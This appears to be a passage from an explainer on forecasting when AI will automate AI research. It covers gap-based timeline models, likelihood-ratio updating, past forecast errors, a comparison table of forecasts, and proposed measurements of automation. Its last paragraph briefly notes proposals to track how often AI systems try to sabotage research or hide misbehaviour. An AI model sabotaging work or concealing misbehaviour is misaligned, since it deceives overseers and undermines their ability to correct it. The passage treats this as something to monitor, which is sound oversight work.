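| Managing several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Specialising in AI companies' own projects | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Becoming fast and cheap enough | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
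| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of the medians | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

The first row is based on time horizons. Using the middle of Lifland's ranges, a system that saturates RE-Bench could reliably do tasks of about 2.7 hours and would need to reach about 90 hours. That takes five doublings, or 15 months at three months each. Lifland's simulation, which allowed for uncertainty and for changes in the doubling time, gave 18 months. The other rows rely much more on judgement.

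Lifland and Jurkovic expected AI to speed up research along the way, so the sums are not forecasts of calendar time. Lifland guessed that a superhuman coder would make algorithmic progress 8.5 times as fast, with smaller speedups before then. He and Jurkovic also subtracted a little time because companies' internal models are better than the ones they release.

Lifland's median from the simulation was December 2028, with an 80% interval from December 2025 to beyond 2050. Jurkovic's median was 2027 and FutureSearch's was 2032, a difference of between four and five years that arose mainly because they judged the gaps differently. The year 2027 was among the most likely single years, but two of the three medians were later. *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027* reports that FutureSearch moved its median to November 2033 after allowing for factors outside the model.

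Technical details also affected the forecasts. In May 2025, Lifland changed how the model handled diminishing returns, among other things, and his median moved to March 2030. Lifland and Jurkovic later found a bug in how the code increased the speedup over time, which changed the median by about nine months. If AI multiplied the pace by 1.1 at the start and 8.5 at the end, the multiplier halfway through should have been 1.87, but the code used 3.06.

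### The main criticism and the newer model

*Comments on AI 2027* objects that this way of forecasting has a poor record, because people are bad at guessing which abilities a job requires and discover new gaps once AI has crossed the ones they listed. One person replied that earlier benchmarks were more obviously far from what a superhuman coder would need, but accepted the warning, since people once thought that an AI system would need general intelligence to master chess.

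The "anything else" row is meant to cover unknown gaps, but nobody can estimate its size from data. Later tests strengthen the objection. The agents that tried to answer unpublished research questions did the engineering well but gave up on promising ideas after small experiments, which shows a weakness in judgement. The definition of a superhuman coder does not include judgement, so even a correct date for that milestone would be little help in predicting when AI could direct research.

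The AI Futures Project replaced the method in December 2025 with a model that doesn't list the gaps separately. Its first milestone is the Automated Coder. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) defines this as the point when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The model used METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) it would take to reach this milestone.

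In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. He had shortened his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He had also cut the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If the horizon doubled every four months, the second change alone would bring the date forward by about six months.

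By August, the team had become less satisfied with this approach. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged that it was unclear what time horizon would be long enough, or whether any finite one would be. They added two other ways to estimate the required compute, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on how much AI speeds up those companies' software engineers (the "uplift"). For the second, which is their favourite, they estimate how quickly "uplift minus 1" doubles and extend the trend until it reaches the level of an Automated Coder.

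Subtracting 1 from uplift leaves only the extra output due to AI. If engineers get 1.5 times as much done with AI and the extra doubles every six months, their uplift will be 2 after six months, 3 after a year and 5 after 18 months. This approach bases the forecast on real work instead of a benchmark, but uplift is hard to measure. Forecasters weight the three approaches differently, so the result still depends heavily on judgement.

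### How much one result should change a forecast

A result is useful evidence if it is much more likely when the forecast event is coming than when it isn't. The ratio of those two probabilities is called the likelihood ratio. To update a forecast, multiply the odds of the event by this ratio:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 25% chance that AI will do AI research without human direction within two years. Out of 400 equally likely futures, this would happen in 100. The table shows how two different results would change the forecast.

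| Likelihood ratio | Futures with the event that show the result | Futures without the event that show the result | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 60 of 100 | 120 of 300 | 60 ÷ 180 = 33% |
| 4 | 80 of 100 | 60 of 300 | 80 ÷ 140 = 57% |

Another record on Anthropic's original training-code test would have a likelihood ratio of at most 1.5, because models have improved on such tasks for more than a year and we would expect that to continue whether or not AI is close to directing research. Claude Opus 5.5's result on TasteVal is stronger evidence because it depends on designing good experiments, although the testers still chose the goal.

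METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI, is the best candidate for a ratio near 4, because it concerns the overall pace of progress and few people expected it. But readers can't check most of the evidence, which should reduce the update. Suppose there is a 50% chance that METR would have reported a doubling whatever was happening, and otherwise the report is as informative as the second row of the table. The report then has a probability of 90% if the event is coming and 60% if it isn't. The ratio falls from 4 to 1.5, and the forecast rises to only 33%. The 50% is probably too pessimistic, given that METR's staff hadn't expected to find a large acceleration, but the example shows how much the update depends on trust in the report.

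Failures also affect the forecast. Suppose authors would reject agents' papers 70% of the time if the event were going to happen and 95% of the time if it weren't. A rejection would then lower the forecast from 25% to about 20%. The change is small because agents might fail today and still succeed within two years.

Forecasters can also easily count the same evidence twice. Two results that each have a likelihood ratio of 1.5 would raise a probability of 25% to 43% if they were independent. But METR's estimate and the ones in Anthropic's system cards use much of the same data, so multiplying their ratios would overstate the evidence. Forecasters who already expected an acceleration should also change their forecasts less. thezvi, for example, had already made major changes before METR's report and made only minor ones after it.

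### How earlier forecasts turned out

Several forecasters expected much less acceleration than METR reported. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, written soon after Claude Mythos Preview came out, Todd cited an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, that AI made researchers about 1.6 times as productive. Todd calculated that this would make overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast. According to thezvi, Greenblatt expected a speedup of 1.15x to 1.3x for 2026.

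The AI Futures Project was surprised too. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate from METR's figures that AI is making Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast. In August, even Kokotajlo, who made their most aggressive forecast, had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November.

These three mistakes were not independent, because Todd relied on Greenblatt's estimate and the AI Futures team told him theirs was similar. The forecasts may also have been less wrong than they look. METR wouldn't be surprised if progress were only 1.3 times as fast as before. If AI caused 80% of that smaller increase, AI alone would have sped up progress by a factor of about 1.23, which is within Greenblatt's range.

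Greenblatt made a clearer mistake about which tasks AI would learn to do. He had expected models to handle software tasks about four times as long as those in METR's test suite if the work was easy to check. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he puts the figure at around 20 times. He also thinks that models' time horizon on typical internal tasks at AI companies is a half to a third of what METR's suite suggests. Together, these estimates imply that models can handle tasks 40 to 60 times as long when the work is easy to check as they can in ordinary company work. Most benchmarks of AI research use tasks that are easy to check, so a forecaster who extrapolates from them alone may expect automation too soon.

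Larger panels have also underestimated AI. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI experts and people with strong forecasting records. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), it concluded that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. This is only weak evidence against the experts' long-range forecasts, because they can underestimate progress on benchmarks and still be right that real work will take longer to automate.

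The original *AI 2027* scenario erred in the other direction, at least until the summer. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* estimated that reality was moving 70–90% as fast as the scenario. By November, the same team thought that the speedup from AI was five months ahead of the scenario. These estimates use different measures, so they don't show that all of the scenario's predictions are now ahead of schedule.

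### Forecasts after METR's report

Thezvi reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Lifland's median forecast for a "superhuman AI researcher" moved from about 2030 to 2027 after the report. The AI Futures Project uses this term for roughly the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. This milestone is harder to reach than the superhuman coder or the Automated Coder because it includes deciding what to research.

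In their November post, Lifland and colleagues compared several ways to predict the date:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent improvement in research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth in staff's self-reported uplift | mid-2028 |
| Extending Anthropic's data on how much research it has automated | late 2027 |
| Extending the growth in uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
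| Their own model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because they rely heavily on METR's report and data from Anthropic. If the recent acceleration proves temporary, most of the dates will be too early.

The last method is the most fragile. It keeps only the simulated histories in which AI already speeds up progress by 1.7x, which was very unlikely under the model. In a typical one of these histories, AI's research judgement had matched a median researcher's by September 2026. TasteVal gives some support for that, but the rejected research papers suggest otherwise. Lifland and colleagues ask what their model got wrong but reach no firm conclusion. When they also required the speedup to have been 1.2x in May, the predicted date moved later.

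Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that a doubling in overall progress means researchers must be working far more than twice as fast. Her calculation has three steps:

1. Progress comes from better algorithms and more training compute. If each normally contributes half and the growth of compute stays the same, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double, since the average of 1 and 3 is 2. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of two to three times.
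2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two are equally important and compute for experiments doesn't grow any faster, labour has to rise by the square of the improvement, or about 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the pace takes more labour as time passes. Cotra's rough estimate for today is about 10 times.

This is close to the 12x that Anthropic's staff reported in informal polls. But Amdahl's law can also reconcile the 12x figure with a similar acceleration, so the match is not strong evidence for Cotra's formula.

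Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation would put superintelligence within a year if the acceleration continued to compound. She reports that Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. The threshold is only a doubling, though, so reaching it would not mean that AI could do research without people.

Others are more cautious. thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and warns against treating superintelligence that year as the expected outcome. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who says METR's report "is missing too much". It adds that even most people who worry about extreme risks from AI still think those risks are more likely a few years away than a few months.

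The next table includes several forecasts from before the report. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave his in May, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel in April and May and published the panel's forecasts in June in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

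| Source and date | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher, without a deliberate slowdown | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
| thezvi, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Under 50% in 2027; surprising if nothing close exists by the end of 2028 without a slowdown |
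| Jack Clark, May 2026 | AI that builds its successor with no human involvement | About 30% by 2027 and 60% by the end of 2028 |
| OpenAI's target | AI system that can advance deep learning and alignment research | March 2028 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AI better than 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050, if it arrives before 2100 |
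| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | Same | Median 2047, if it arrives before 2100 |

Part of the difference between 2027 and 2050 comes from the definitions. An AI system could automate AI research while falling short of top professionals in law, teaching or management. But the AI Futures team gives a substantial chance that AI will automate all white-collar work before 2028, so forecasters also disagree about how quickly AI would move from research to other jobs.

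OpenAI's date is a goal, which a company may set partly to motivate staff and investors. The Indian Express quotes the company as "making strong progress" towards it, but that doesn't give a probability of success. The panel's survey predates METR's report, so the panel might now give earlier dates.

### Which measurements would help most

Better forecasts need measurements that would look different depending on whether AI was close to directing research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, published in March 2026, proposes 14 measures of automation, progress and oversight. Chan and colleagues stress that none of them is sufficient alone. These seem the most useful for the forecasts above:

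| Measurement | What it could show |
|---|---|
| Compute needed to reach a fixed score, compared year by year | How fast algorithms and data are improving |
| How researchers divide their time | Which work AI has taken over and what still limits the pace |
| People alone, AI alone and mixed teams on the same research tasks | Whether human direction still improves the result |
| How a company divides its compute | Whether it is moving chips from experiments to AI workers |
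| Compute's share of research spending | Whether AI is replacing human labour |
| Actions that AI can take without approval | How much authority people have actually handed over |

Tracking the compute needed to reach a fixed score and recording how researchers spend their time would address the biggest uncertainties. If the compute needed started to fall much faster, software progress would be accelerating, whatever staff thought about their own productivity. The time records would then help to show whether AI was responsible.

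Comparing AI alone with mixed teams of people and AI would be the most direct test of whether AI can do research without human direction. If AI alone did as well on open-ended questions, people would no longer be adding much. The tasks would have to include choosing research ideas. These trials are expensive because they need skilled researchers, and the result would depend on how good those researchers were.

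Some of the other measures are easier to collect. Companies already know how much they spend on staff and computing, and Chan and colleagues consider this information relatively straightforward to track. But spending data is also easier to misread, since compute's share can rise just because chips have become more expensive. Tracking researchers' time takes special software and raises privacy concerns.

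Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report sensitive figures to governments in confidence, perhaps as totals for the whole industry. Totals would protect trade secrets, but they could hide an acceleration at one company. Outside organisations can estimate headcount and compute use from public sources.

Outsiders can also watch chip rental prices. Todd argues that if AI workers become much more valuable, the price of renting chips should rise towards the value of the work the chips can do. Rental prices had historically fallen by about 30% a year, but they rose by about 30% in the four months before he wrote. Growing demand for coding agents could explain that rise without any acceleration in AI research, so rental prices are more useful for confirming an acceleration already seen in other measurements.

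Forecasts of danger depend on more than the pace of research. Chan and colleagues also want companies to record how often AI systems try to sabotage research or hide misbehaviour, and how many errors in AI-written work human reviewers miss. If those numbers rose while research accelerated, the same forecast date for full automation would be much more worrying.
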